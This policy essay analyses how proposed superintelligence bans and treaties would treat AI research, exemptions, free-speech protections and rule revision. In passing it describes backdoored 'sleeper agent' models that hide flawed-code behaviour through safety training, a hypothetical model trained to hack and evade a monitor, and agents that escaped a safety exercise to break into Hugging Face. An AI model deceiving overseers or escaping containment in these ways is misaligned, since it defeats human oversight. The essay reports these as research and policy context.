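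The UK bill creates a bigger problem because its clause covers all AI research, including safety research. In 2023 OpenAI used GPT-4 to write an explanation of what each of the 307,200 neurons in a version of GPT-2 does. That would probably be legal, because people designed the procedure. But an agent that chose its own hypotheses about a model's inner workings and tested them without asking would be doing automated AI research. Several companies hope to use this kind of help to make advanced AI safe. Scher and colleagues call relying on it an irresponsible gamble, so some supporters of a ban might see restricting it as a benefit.

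**Model compression.** Compression makes a trained model smaller and cheaper to run, for example by storing each weight with fewer digits, so that a language model can fit on a phone. The four kinds of research in Article VIII concern the cost of developing models, which compression does not obviously reduce, but the commentary also lists advances in running them. The line between running and developing models became less clear in 2023, when Tim Dettmers and colleagues at the University of Washington used compression to further train a model with 65 billion weights on a single graphics card, hardware that no inspector would look for. Under the UK bill, compression is legal as long as people direct it.

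Engineers use the same commercial software to design chips for cars, phones and AI. The treaty restricts the design of better AI chips, so the software would stay legal, but using it for that purpose would not. The treaty uses the word "dramatically" to set a minimum improvement for algorithms but sets none for chips, although its opening words about materially advancing towards superintelligence may supply one.

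In 2025 Google DeepMind described AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models propose changes to a program and an automatic test selects the best ones. It simplified a circuit in Google's next AI chip and cut the training time of Gemini models by 1%. On a strict reading, the treaty would prohibit the first result but not the second, although Clause 6 lists both the design of AI hardware and the improvement of AI systems. Google would argue that people wrote the test and engineers checked the circuit, though they checked it after AlphaEvolve had proposed it.

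**AI-written code.** This case matters most because AI-written code is everyday practice at the companies a ban is aimed at. Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI already writes most of the code at major AI companies. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* that its agents had completed without help an estimated 46% of the research tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The agents did well at monitoring training runs (79%) and badly at writing the code that serves models to users (25%). Google DeepMind described more modest automation in October, according to Decrypt, with about 88% of its code changes still needing a person to steer or contribute.

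Suppose an engineer asks an agent to speed up the program that feeds data to the chips, and reviews the new code before anyone uses it. The engineer set the objective and the agent chose the method. If writing the code is a "material stage", nobody approved the method in advance, and a great many of OpenAI's unaided tasks could be offences. If the next stage is using the code, one review at the end is enough, and clause 14 would change very little about how frontier companies work today. The words "to a substantial extent" do not settle this, since they could refer to the agent's share of one task or of the whole company's research. Article VIII avoids the problem because it depends on what the research would achieve, regardless of who or what wrote the code.

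### Anthropic's two-week wait

Anthropic has adopted a limit on automated research that does not depend on counting approvals. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), called pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" but wanted development to slow down. He proposed a law to prevent what he calls full recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their successors without human intervention or understanding. He sees no harm in AI writing data filters and speeding up chip calculations, which it has done for years. The law would have to draw a line somewhere between these uses and full recursive self-improvement.

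Dario Amodei suggests a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days during which a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities could not be used to improve future frontier models. An agency could extend the period. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes the voluntary version that Anthropic will try in the meantime. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for "research aimed at improving the capabilities" of later models.

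The wait covers a great deal of work, because it applies to the new model's help with capabilities research however closely people supervise it. It also leaves a lot out:

- Older models can go on doing the same research throughout the 14 days.
- The new model can do safety research, write product code and serve customers.
- A series of small improvements, none of which clearly advances the frontier, might never trigger it.
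- It binds only Anthropic, which calls it an experiment and can end it.

The phrase "research aimed at" is also a test of purpose, with the usual drawbacks. An engineer who uses the new model to repair a data pipeline may be helping both safety and capabilities teams. But compliance is easier to check than a company's motives, since logs record which model did which job on which day. Anthropic has given outside evaluators, including METR, SecureBio and Accenture, "employee-like access" to its models (Johnson 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*), so they could presumably look at the logs.

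The same essay announced a delay in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reported that Anthropic would not begin pretraining its next model until at least January. According to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), the company wanted better security for its model weights and better alignment, meaning that the model reliably behaves as intended, and no incident had prompted the decision. Research on algorithms continued. It makes sense to target research separately from training partly because a company can suspend a large run for six weeks and still have better methods at the end.

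Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated the effects for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The pretraining delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thought the model slightly underestimated this. A 14-day wait would do more if Anthropic kept it up for every model, postponing the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. A legal wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. Lifland gives wide ranges for these forecasts, which concern technology that does not exist yet, but the ranking of the three delays seems sound.

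The Swedish mathematician Häggström was scathing about the two-week waits. He assumed that six more generations of models would pass before Anthropic lost control of its AI, so the waits would add up to 84 days. His complaint about the length is fair, but a legislator could keep the method and choose a longer wait, such as a year. The law would still need a workable test for "significantly greater capabilities", which brings back the problems of defining by capability.

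### The gain-of-function pause

Biologists have already worked under rules that depend on an experiment's expected result. Gain-of-function research gives a germ new or stronger abilities, often to learn which natural changes would be dangerous. In 2011 Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin each reported altering H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. In the summer of 2014 American government laboratories mishandled anthrax and bird flu, and workers found forgotten vials of smallpox on a government campus near Washington. That October the White House paused new funding for some gain-of-function work and asked scientists with existing grants to stop voluntarily.

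Officials have since rewritten the definition three times.

| Rule | Germs covered | Test |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 funding pause | Influenza, SARS and MERS viruses | "Reasonably anticipated" to make the virus more harmful, or more transmissible through the air, in mammals |
| 2017 health department framework | Germs likely to spread widely and cause severe disease in people | "Reasonably anticipated" to create, transfer or use an enhanced version, with exceptions for surveillance and vaccine work |
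| 2024 White House policy | Listed germs and toxins, and any germ that research might turn into a pandemic threat | "Reasonably anticipated", which the policy defines, to have one of several listed outcomes |
| 2025 executive order | Any infectious agent or toxin | Could have "significant societal consequences" and would "seek or achieve" one of seven outcomes |

The pause immediately affected people few critics had in mind. Ralph Baric, a coronavirus specialist at the University of North Carolina, was adapting the MERS virus to mice. Ordinary mice don't fall ill with MERS, so laboratories lacked a cheap way to test vaccines and drugs. The pause covered his work because it forbade making the virus more harmful in mammals, even though adapting a virus to mice may well make it less dangerous to people. According to the *New York Times*, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American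 funder of medical research, stopped 21 projects and later exempted ten of them, five on flu and five on MERS. The scientists lost time, but nobody went to prison and officials could correct the mistake.

Scientists on the other side thought the government was doing too little. Marc Lipsitch of Harvard and Thomas Inglesby of Johns Hopkins estimated in 2014 that each year of work on such flu viruses in one high-security laboratory would cause between 2,000 and 1.4 million deaths on average, because of the small chance of starting a pandemic. Fouchier calculated that his laboratory would cause a pandemic less than once in 33 billion years. Officials choosing which projects to release had no agreed estimate of the risk.

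The government's biosecurity advisers concluded in 2016 that only a small subset of gain-of-function research needed extra oversight, and the narrower 2017 framework replaced the pause. Funders now had to refer risky proposals to a departmental committee, which had reviewed only three projects by 2021. Richard Ebright, a Rutgers biologist who wanted much stricter control, complained that the agencies funding the research decided which proposals the committee would see. In 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes, reported that the department had never explained "reasonably anticipated", a phrase that had applied to American virology research for more than eight years, so officials could interpret it subjectively and inconsistently.

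The 2024 policy finally defined the standard. Scientists with relevant expertise must expect the outcome "with a non-trivial likelihood". They need not be confident it will happen, but an outcome that is technically possible though highly unlikely does not count. The policy also required researchers to assess their own projects first, and was due to take effect on 6 May 2025.

The day before, President Trump ordered officials to replace it within 120 days and to pause federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in the meantime. The NIH gave its grant holders until the end of June to identify affected projects. In July *Science* reported that the agency was suspending dozens of studies, some of them on tuberculosis. Tuberculosis researchers routinely breed drug-resistant bacteria to find out how a drug works, and making a germ resistant to treatment is one of the order's seven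 outcomes. Microbiologists complained that the definition was vague and far too broad, while Ebright and other longtime supporters of tighter control welcomed the order. The White House missed its early September deadline for the new policy, so the temporary definition lasted longer than planned.

### Results that nobody expected

The best-known failure of the "reasonably anticipated" test involved EcoHealth Alliance, a New York non-profit that used NIH money to fund work on bat coronaviruses at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. In 2016 NIH staff asked whether the pause applied to this work. They accepted that it did not, since nobody had shown that these bat viruses infected people, but they required the scientists to stop and tell the NIH at once if any of the combined viruses grew more than ten times as well as the original.

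In a later experiment, mice with a human receptor became sicker from one of the combined viruses than from the original. The NIH told Congress in 2021 that the result was unexpected and that EcoHealth had failed to report it immediately. It added that the viruses could not have become the one that causes Covid-19 because they were too distantly related to it. EcoHealth answered that it had reported the data in 2018 and that the difference in viral growth had disappeared by the end of the experiment. The government barred EcoHealth from federal funding for five years in January 2025.

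The experts made their forecast in good faith, but it was wrong, so it did not help. The tenfold limit was better because it applied regardless of what anyone had expected. But the two sides still disagreed about whether the scientists had crossed it, because the condition did not specify when to measure.

Forecasting is probably harder in AI. The 2017 paper that introduced the transformer was mainly about translating English into German and French. Under Article VIII, an official would very likely have classified it as research on an application, which the treaty encourages, and so approved the largest jump that Scher and colleagues cite. Officials would more often make the opposite error of restricting research that turns out to achieve little. Almost every paper on optimisers aims to make training cheaper, and most achieve little. In 2021, Robin Schmidt and colleagues compared 15 popular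 optimisers over more than 50,000 training runs and found no clear overall winner, and the old standard, Adam, was still hard to beat. A regulator could restrict the whole field if a "non-trivial likelihood" of success is enough, but almost nobody if success has to be probable.

A ban on expected results can therefore be a reason for officials to review a project if they can clear it within weeks, but it should not be the basis for criminal liability. Clause 6 is better designed than Article VIII in this respect because researchers know their objective, and the clause applies based on what would follow if they achieved it. Neither the researcher nor a jury has to estimate the chance of success. This works only for objectives as specific as automated AI research, and only if the bill makes clear how much human approval is enough.

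A rule like the one for the bat viruses seems more promising for unintended discoveries. A law could require anyone whose new method matches a standard model's score with less than half the computation to stop, report it and wait for an answer, and could punish only those who carried on or hid the result. Measuring this on a small model is cheap and safe, an advantage virologists don't have. Article IX already includes a secure channel for reporting "inadvertent discoveries". The rule would produce many false alarms, because gains on small models often vanish on large ones. It would also be less effective at containment than in biology, because staff would still remember an algorithm after the laboratory had deleted it. The law would have to specify the model, the test and the moment of measurement, or defendants could argue, as EcoHealth did, that their results hadn't crossed the threshold.

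## Exemptions and the freedom to do research

When a ban catches legitimate work, drafters usually add a clause that lets the work continue, as the Wassenaar members did for people who report software flaws. They can write the clause as an exclusion, an exemption, a defence or a licence, and the choice determines who has to prove what at trial.

### Four ways to let research through

An exclusion removes something from the definition, so the ban does not apply to it. In *R v Hunt* (1987), police had found a man with a powder that contained morphine. The regulations allowed anyone to possess certain preparations with no more than 0.2% morphine, and the prosecution's analyst had not said how much this powder contained. The House of Lords quashed his conviction because the prosecution had to prove that the powder was a kind the law prohibited.

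An exemption excludes certain people or activities from a ban without changing the definition of what is banned. American drug law exempts doctors who prescribe as their registration allows. In *Ruan v. United States* (2022), the Supreme Court held that once a doctor produces evidence of being authorised, prosecutors must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the doctor knowingly or intentionally went beyond that authority. English courts interpret each statute to decide which side bears the burden of proof on an exemption.

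A defence is a legally accepted reason that the accused gives for doing something forbidden. Someone caught with a kitchen knife in the street must persuade the court that they probably had a good reason for carrying it.

A licence is permission that an official gives beforehand. In *R v Edwards* (1975), the Court of Appeal upheld a conviction for selling alcohol without a licence, although the prosecution had offered no evidence that the defendant lacked one. Anyone who has a licence can easily produce it.

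A researcher who might face a life sentence should prefer an exclusion, or failing that a licence, because either can establish that the work is legal before it begins, whereas a defence helps only after an arrest.

### What the AI texts allow

Article 2 of the EU's AI Act contains two exclusions for research. The first covers AI developed and used for the "sole purpose of scientific research and development", so a university loses it if it also sells access to its model. The second covers research, testing and development on any AI, commercial or not, before it goes on the market, except tests in real-world conditions. Both suit a law that mainly regulates products, but in a ban on development they would exempt nearly everything, because a superintelligence would start as unreleased research.

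The MIRI draft treaty does not restrict small training runs and works like a licensing system above 10²² FLOP. Its technical agency may grant "carveouts" for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and anything else its director considers safe. These can exceed the 10²⁴ FLOP ceiling under supervision, though the United States and China could each veto them. Article II would require the parties to assume that any unauthorised run above the limits is aimed at superintelligence. The draft does not specify whether a developer could rebut that assumption.

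The UK superintelligence bill goes furthest in ruling out defences. Under clause 7(3), a person accused of intentional development or facilitation cannot argue that the work had benefits, that it followed a voluntary safety code, or that it was "an adjunct to research for other purposes".

Ruling out good intentions as a defence changes little, because English courts rarely accept a good motive anyway. In *Chandler v DPP* (1964), the House of Lords upheld the convictions of anti-nuclear campaigners who had planned to block an airbase, and would not let them argue that disarmament would benefit the country. Ruling out the adjunct argument matters more, because the offence covers activities "designed to" develop or facilitate a superintelligence, and a company could otherwise say that its project was designed to do something else.

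Clause 7(3) does not apply to the reckless version of the offence, where a court asks what a reasonable person would have done and could weigh a large benefit against a small risk. It also bars only voluntary codes, so a company could still cite a statutory one. But ControlAI's bill contains no research code and gives the Home Secretary no power to license a project. The ban also binds the Crown, so the government's own AI Security Institute would have no more freedom than a company.

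Sanders and Casar mention no research exemption in their summary. But they want the new federal agency to monitor frontier systems for dangerous capabilities and supervise the removal of those capabilities, which would require research on how to do both.

### A safety team that trains a dangerous model

Safety researchers sometimes deliberately build models with the dangerous behaviour they want to prevent. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, trained models to write secure code when told that the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told that it was 2024. The bad behaviour persisted through standard safety training, and one method, training the models on prompts that had provoked the behaviour, taught them to hide it better. Researchers call such models "model organisms", after the mice, fruit flies and other species that biologists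 use in experiments.

Suppose another team trains an existing model to break into computer networks and conceal what it is doing, to test whether the team's monitoring software notices. The model has 70 billion weights and the team uses 100 million tokens of examples. The training takes about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP by the formula the European Commission uses.

| Text | Effect on the experiment |
|---|---|
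| EU AI Act | Excluded, as long as the team doesn't release the model |
| MIRI draft treaty | Allowed without approval, at less than a two-hundredth of the level where monitoring starts |
| UK superintelligence bill | Probably a crime, because the team means to improve a listed skill, hacking |
| Sanders–Casar bill | Uncertain, because the published summary doesn't clearly cover it but the introduced bill probably does |

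The treaty handles this case best because its restrictions depend mostly on size. If the experiment were much larger, the team would need approval, and the technical agency could order it to stop if monitoring revealed "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", which the experiment is designed to produce.

The British result depends on which trait the researchers train into the model. A repeat of *Sleeper Agents* would probably be legal, since planting flaws in code is not one of the four precursor skills. Teaching the model to exploit those flaws would be illegal, and clause 7(3) would exclude the team's most natural arguments: that it wanted to make AI safer, that it followed its company's safety policy, and that better hacking was only a means of testing the monitor.

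The team's position is less clear under the American bill. According to Sanders and Casar's summary, the bill penalizes breaking the ban on superintelligence or the pause on advanced AI, and neither clearly covers this experiment. According to Reason and Roll Call, the introduced bill also bars systems with a precursor characteristic, such as hacking or deceiving humans, and this model would have one.

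Even if nobody were allowed to build dangerous models, people would still need to study them, because powerful models already exist and many are free to download. Supporters of a ban also usually describe it as lasting until superintelligence can be made safe. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the restrictions after, among other things, researchers have spent years successfully solving alignment problems. If the ban stopped those researchers from experimenting, the conditions for lifting it would be much harder to meet.

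### How companies could abuse a safety exemption

An exemption for "AI safety research" with no further conditions would be easy to exploit. In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues published an influential version of a technique that trains models on human judgements of their answers. The work was partly safety research, but five years later the technique helped make ChatGPT a successful product. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren and colleagues found that scores on many safety tests rise with a model's general ability. A company could therefore train a stronger model and truthfully report higher safety scores.

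Whaling shows how far a research exemption can be stretched. The international whaling convention lets governments permit the killing of whales "for purposes of scientific research". After a moratorium on commercial whaling took effect in the 1980s, Japan began issuing research permits and sold the meat. Australia sued, and in 2014 the International Court of Justice ruled against Japan's Antarctic programme. Japan had killed about 3,600 minke whales since 2005 and could cite only two peer-reviewed papers based on the programme's results. The judges asked whether the programme's design and conduct were reasonable for its stated scientific aims, rather than trying to establish officials' motives. They found that it killed more whales than those aims justified.

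A court could ask an AI company the same kind of question, such as why a study of deception needs a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP. But it would be asking after the run, and a superintelligence would do far more damage than whaling under a false research permit. A fixed limit would be safer. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets laboratories make less than 100 grams a year of the most dangerous chemicals for medicine or research without special approval, and caps each country's stock at one tonne.

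An exemption for safety research could cover only modifications that use less than 10²² FLOP, on models that are already public and machines with no internet connection. The exemption should require this isolation because the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face escaped from a safety exercise.

In *Sleeper Agents*, the hidden behaviour was most persistent in the largest models, so a team confined to small models by the limit might conclude that a safety method works when it fails at the frontier. Larger experiments would need a licence, as research on human embryos already does in Britain. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 makes it a crime to do this research without a licence, and no licence may allow a laboratory to keep an embryo developing beyond 14 days.

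### The exemption from America's digital-lock law

Copyright law provides the best record of how a research exemption has worked under a broad ban. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 forbids bypassing the digital locks that control access to copyrighted works. Software is copyrighted, so the ban covered people who bypassed a device's protections to look for security flaws. Congress included permanent exceptions for security testing and encryption research, but wrote them narrowly.

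Section 1201 affected researchers early on. In 2001 the Princeton computer scientist Edward Felten withdrew a paper about weaknesses in music-protection technology after the recording industry warned him of legal action, and presented it four months later. In 2005 Felten and his student Alex Halderman learned that copy-protection software on Sony BMG's music CDs was endangering customers' computers. They delayed disclosing the problem for several weeks while they consulted lawyers about section 1201, and another researcher exposed the software first.

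Congress had also created what it called a fail-safe, which lets the Librarian of Congress exempt particular uses every three years on the advice of the head of the Copyright Office. According to the rule in the Federal Register (2024), petitioners must show that the ban will more likely than not hinder lawful uses over the next three years. Researchers must therefore prove this before they start their work.

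A general exemption for good-faith security research arrived only in 2015, seventeen years after the ban. It covered devices made mainly for consumers, along with cars and some medical implants, and most of it took effect a year later. Since then each revision has loosened it:

- In 2018 the Librarian removed the limit on types of device and relaxed the requirement for a controlled setting, as the University of Colorado law clinic that had argued for both changes recounts in TLPC's *Section 1201 Security Research Exemption*.
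- The 2018 text, which Rapid7 (2018) reprinted, still protected only research that "does not violate any applicable law". The clinic had objected that researchers could not know every law that might apply.
- In 2021 the Librarian dropped that condition, as infojustice reported. Researchers who break another law are still liable under it, but no longer lose the exemption too.

The current wording is a useful model. The researcher must access the program solely for good-faith testing, investigation or correction of a flaw, in an environment designed to avoid harm. The findings must serve primarily to make devices or their users safer, and nobody may use them in a way that helps copyright infringement. The exemption is not limited to any profession or institution, so an amateur can qualify. Nobody opposed the exemption's renewal in 2024, which suggests that it has done copyright owners little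 harm.

The Librarian of Congress can exempt the act of breaking a digital lock, but cannot exempt the making or distribution of the tools. An exemption also lapses if nobody petitions to renew it. In 2021 the Copyright Office supported an exemption that let disabled people play video games with alternative controllers, and urged Congress to make it permanent. Nobody filed a renewal petition, so the exemption ended in 2024.

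AI researchers asked for an exemption in the same round. They wanted to study whether generative AI produces biased, sexually explicit or infringing material, and feared that getting around safeguards such as account checks would break the law. The Commerce Department's telecommunications agency supported them, citing researchers who described a chilling effect, although it thought section 1201 did not cover most of the planned work. The Copyright Office refused because it found that the researchers' difficulties came from companies' control over their own platforms, which an exemption would not change. Suzy Wilson, an official there, said the refusal was no judgement on the research, which "simply is not within the scope of 1201", according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024). The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's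 *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* criticised the continued lack of a clear safe harbour for good-faith AI research.

In the round now under way, petitioners asked to renew the exemption for security research, among others, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Petitions to Renew Prior Exemptions*. The office announced in October 2026 that it intended to renew every existing exemption except one for repairing medical devices. That exemption had drawn serious opposition and now needs fresh evidence, according to the office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*. Renewed exemptions would run until October 2030.

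A three-year cycle would be slow for AI, where a new kind of experiment can become standard within months. Security researchers could also show that the ban was harming specific lawful work, because people had done that work before and after it. AI safety researchers may find this harder, since a team that has never been allowed to build a dangerous model would have much less evidence.

### Source code and the First Amendment

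In the United States, the Constitution may protect some research even if Congress exempts none of it. The leading cases arose from export limits on encryption. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle, and the State Department told him he needed an arms-export licence to publish it. In 1999 a federal appeals court ruled that his source code, the version of a program that people write and read, was speech, and that the licensing rules were an unlawful restraint on it. The court then withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing, so the 1999 ruling is not binding.

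Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs online for his course on computer law. Officials let him export a printed chapter containing code but demanded a licence for the same code in electronic form. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It added that a court must also consider what the code does, and sent the case back to be reconsidered under the relaxed rules.

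In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the magazine *2600* had posted a program that unlocks DVDs. The court agreed that the program was speech but upheld an order to remove it, reasoning that section 1201 targeted what the program did and not any idea it expressed. Courts apply an intermediate test to such laws, which must serve an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech without burdening much more speech than necessary.

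Matthew Green, a cryptographer, and Andrew Huang, an engineer, later challenged section 1201 itself. In 2022 the D.C. Circuit found that the law probably did not violate their rights as writers of circumvention code, according to Mondaq's *DMCA Survives Another First Amendment Challenge*. They then argued that the whole section was unconstitutional. Their lawyers at EFF (2024) described the exemption process, which takes place every three years, as a licensing system for speech without the usual safeguards. The D.C. Circuit rejected the challenge in *Green v. United States Department of Justice* (2024). It treated the section as a regulation of conduct and also upheld the exemption process, according to Mondaq's *DC Circuit Rejects First Amendment Challenge to the DMCA*.

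Case law on AI itself is less developed. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing a mother's lawsuit against the chatbot company Character.AI over her son's suicide, declined at an early stage to hold that a chatbot's output is speech. A challenge to a development ban would concern the making of a model rather than its output. *TikTok v. Garland* (2025) is a better guide to how the Supreme Court might approach such a challenge. The Court assumed that forcing TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app burdened speech, applied the intermediate test, and deferred to Congress's predictions about national security.

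### Publishing a method and running a training job

These cases suggest that the law could distinguish limits on compute from limits on publication. Operating thousands of chips for three months is conduct, and a compute limit applies whatever the developer wants to express, so such a limit would probably pass intermediate scrutiny. A rule against publishing certain methods restricts writing based on its subject, which normally triggers strict scrutiny, and courts are even more suspicious of requirements to get approval before publishing.

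The MIRI draft treaty's ban on publishing or teaching prohibited research is a rule of this kind. Scher and colleagues cite the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 as a precedent. It treats information about designing nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, thinks of it. They acknowledge that no court has settled whether this is constitutional. In 1979 a judge stopped *The Progressive* magazine from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government abandoned the case six months later, after a newspaper had published similar information.

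The teaching ban has somewhat better support. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court let Congress punish people who trained designated terrorist groups, even in peaceful skills such as petitioning the United Nations. But the Court stressed that the law left people free to speak and write independently. A ban on coaching a company that is breaking the compute limit could follow that model, but a ban on lecturing to students could not.

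Scher and colleagues suggest that governments could begin restricting research through its publication and funding. In the United States, Congress may decline to fund a kind of research, as the White House did with gain-of-function work, but punishing somebody for publishing a paper is about the hardest restriction to defend.

Model weights may have a weaker claim to First Amendment protection than source code. *Junger* protected source code because people read it, but nobody can see an idea by reading billions of numbers. A court might give some weight to the fact that researchers study them, but it would be easier to treat sharing weights as handing over a machine. In January 2025 the Commerce Department placed export controls on the weights of the most advanced models, those trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, but exempted models with published weights. It withdrew the rule that May.

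Export law's exclusion for fundamental research is a more durable protection. A 1985 directive from President Ronald Reagan defined this as research whose results "ordinarily are published and shared broadly within the scientific community". The export rules do not control information from such research if the researchers intend to publish it. Researchers lose the protection if they let a sponsor decide whether the results may be published, although a sponsor may check a draft for its own trade secrets. The exclusion covers only information, so a laboratory still needs a licence to ship controlled equipment abroad.

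Copying this exclusion into an AI ban would protect university groups, but it would also protect the discoveries that most worry the ban's supporters. Google's researchers published the transformer openly, for example, and it would have spread more slowly if they had kept it secret. A drafter who wants the law to survive in an American court probably has to allow such publication and rely on limiting what people may do with the published methods.

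### Academic freedom in Europe

European law protects research more explicitly, but also allows governments to limit it more openly. Article 13 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights declares scientific research free of constraint, but Article 52 allows a law to restrict it if the restriction is proportionate and leaves the essence of the right intact. Germany's constitution protects research without listing any grounds for limiting it, yet in 2010 the country's Constitutional Court upheld strict rules on genetically modified crops. The judges reasoned that legislators had a special duty of care while the technology's long-term effects remained uncertain. A government defending an AI ban would rely heavily on that reasoning.

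The EU Charter no longer applies in British courts, so a British researcher would depend on Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects freedom of expression. The European Court of Human Rights has held that the article covers academics' freedom to share knowledge and to express opinions about their institutions. That helps someone publishing a paper much more than someone running a training job. The UK bill mentions Article 10 once, in its definition of manipulation, which excludes an AI's ability to persuade people to do something if the resulting act is expression that the article protects. The bill gives researchers no similar protection.

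Restrictions under Article 10 must be necessary in a democratic society, and judges often consider whether a milder rule would have achieved the same aim. Parliament already allows licences for small quantities of nerve agents and for work on human embryos, which would otherwise be covered by criminal bans. A safety researcher prosecuted for an experiment on a public model could ask why Parliament had not created a similar licence for AI.

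## Who fixes the details and revises them

Someone must settle the details of a law that bans a kind of training run or licenses one for safety research, such as how many computing operations are too many or what improvement in hacking ability counts as "material". If the statute settles them, anyone can look them up, but they become outdated and only another statute can change them. A regulator can revise them within months. But a lawful project may then become a crime just as quickly, and officials may use the power carelessly or against a company they dislike.

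### Splitting the definition

In *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* (late 2024), the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a research group, compared definitions set by statute with those set by agencies. Statutes are hard to pass, which gives them more democratic legitimacy, and courts have fewer grounds for overturning them. Agencies usually know more about the technology and can change their rules faster. Congress can also combine the two approaches by writing a general definition itself and authorising an agency to write and update a detailed one.

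A combined definition needs a fallback in case the agency does nothing. President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI described dangerous models in general terms and told the Commerce Department to write technical conditions and update them regularly. Until it did, a threshold of 10²⁶ operations applied. The department still hadn't replaced this threshold when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

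The California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024 had a similar fallback. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million to train. From 2027 a state agency would have set the compute threshold, and the old one would have stayed if the agency missed the date. But the agency could not have changed the $100 million threshold. DeepSeek put the cost of the final training run for V3, the model R1 is based on, at about $5.6 million, so lowering the compute threshold would not have brought either model under the bill.

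An earlier version of the same bill covered any model that a developer could reasonably expect to perform as well as a 2024 model trained with 10²⁶ operations. This definition would not have needed updating as algorithms improved, but developers would have had to forecast a model's performance before training it.

LawAI also describes a definition based on what regulators know. American law restricts the manufacture of "new" chemicals, meaning those not on a list kept by the Environmental Protection Agency. A law could similarly treat a model as frontier until officials understand its abilities and risks. This definition suits a testing regime but would be a poor basis for a ban, because a model would no longer meet the definition once officials understood it, even if they had found it dangerous.

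### Who would revise each definition

| Text | Who decides | How long a change takes | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK bill, new precursor skill | Home Secretary | Weeks | Both Houses of Parliament must approve |
| UK bill, safety precautions | Home Secretary | Weeks | Written assessment, and Parliament can object |
| Sanders–Casar bill | New Department of Artificial Intelligence | Months to years, for most federal rules | Advisory board and courts |
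| MIRI draft treaty | Executive Council, at first the United States and China | As long as the two need to agree | Neither can outvote the other |
| EU AI Act, compute threshold | European Commission | Three to six months after the Commission adopts it | Parliament or member states can block it |
| California SB 53 | State legislature, on yearly advice | At least one legislative session | Ordinary vote |

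Clause 13 of ControlAI's bill sets out the most careful procedure. Before making rules on precautions, the Home Secretary must give Parliament a "precautionary assessment" describing how developers might improve a listed skill and how each precaution would reduce that risk. The assessment must also give evidence that the precautions are adequate together and restrict no more than the risks require. The Home Secretary must review it at least every six months.

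If the rules required developers to remove every discussion of software flaws from their training data, the Home Secretary would have to explain why a narrower filter for working attack code was not enough. A company could then use a weak explanation to challenge the rules in court.

But this duty covers only the precautions. The Home Secretary could add a new precursor skill without such an assessment, and people could then face a life sentence for improving it. Both Houses would have to approve the addition, but they can't amend regulations, and the House of Commons has not rejected any since 1979. The bill also requires a vote to remove a single chip supplier from the official register, but no vote on the precautions that every developer must follow.

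A skill counts as a precursor only once regulations specify it, but the bill sets no deadline for those regulations, and its offences take effect three months after it becomes law. If the regulations came late, the provisions on precursor skills would have nothing to apply to, and prosecutors would have to rely on the definition of superintelligence itself. Later changes to the regulations could also take effect in the middle of a training run, so a drafter should require a few months' notice of any stricter rule, except in an emergency.

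British courts are a further check, because they can quash regulations even though they cannot strike down an Act. In 2023 the Home Secretary, Suella Braverman, used regulations to define "serious disruption" in protest law as anything "more than minor". The campaign group Liberty sued, and the High Court quashed the regulations in 2024. The Court of Appeal upheld that decision in 2025. A Home Secretary who listed ordinary programming as a precursor skill could expect a similar challenge.

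Under the Sanders–Casar bill, the new department would write the rules with advice from a board of experts. Roll Call reports that companies would also need the department's final approval before releasing a model to the public. The department would therefore settle much of the detail in decisions on individual companies. It could adapt these decisions quickly, but other developers would learn nothing from them unless it published its reasons. The pause on advanced AI would last until the department was ready. If Congress refused to fund the department, or the Senate refused to confirm its head, the temporary pause could last for years. Congress could prevent that by adding an end date that only a new vote could extend.

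The MIRI draft treaty gives the most power to the fewest people. Scher and colleagues want a small Executive Council because an agreement is easier to change when few parties have to consent. The Wassenaar Arrangement supports their argument, since its 41 members needed four years to repair one definition. But every other country in the coalition would have to use its own criminal law to enforce thresholds that Washington and Beijing had chosen. In most democracies, parliament would have to approve each change or pass a law in advance accepting whatever the council decided.

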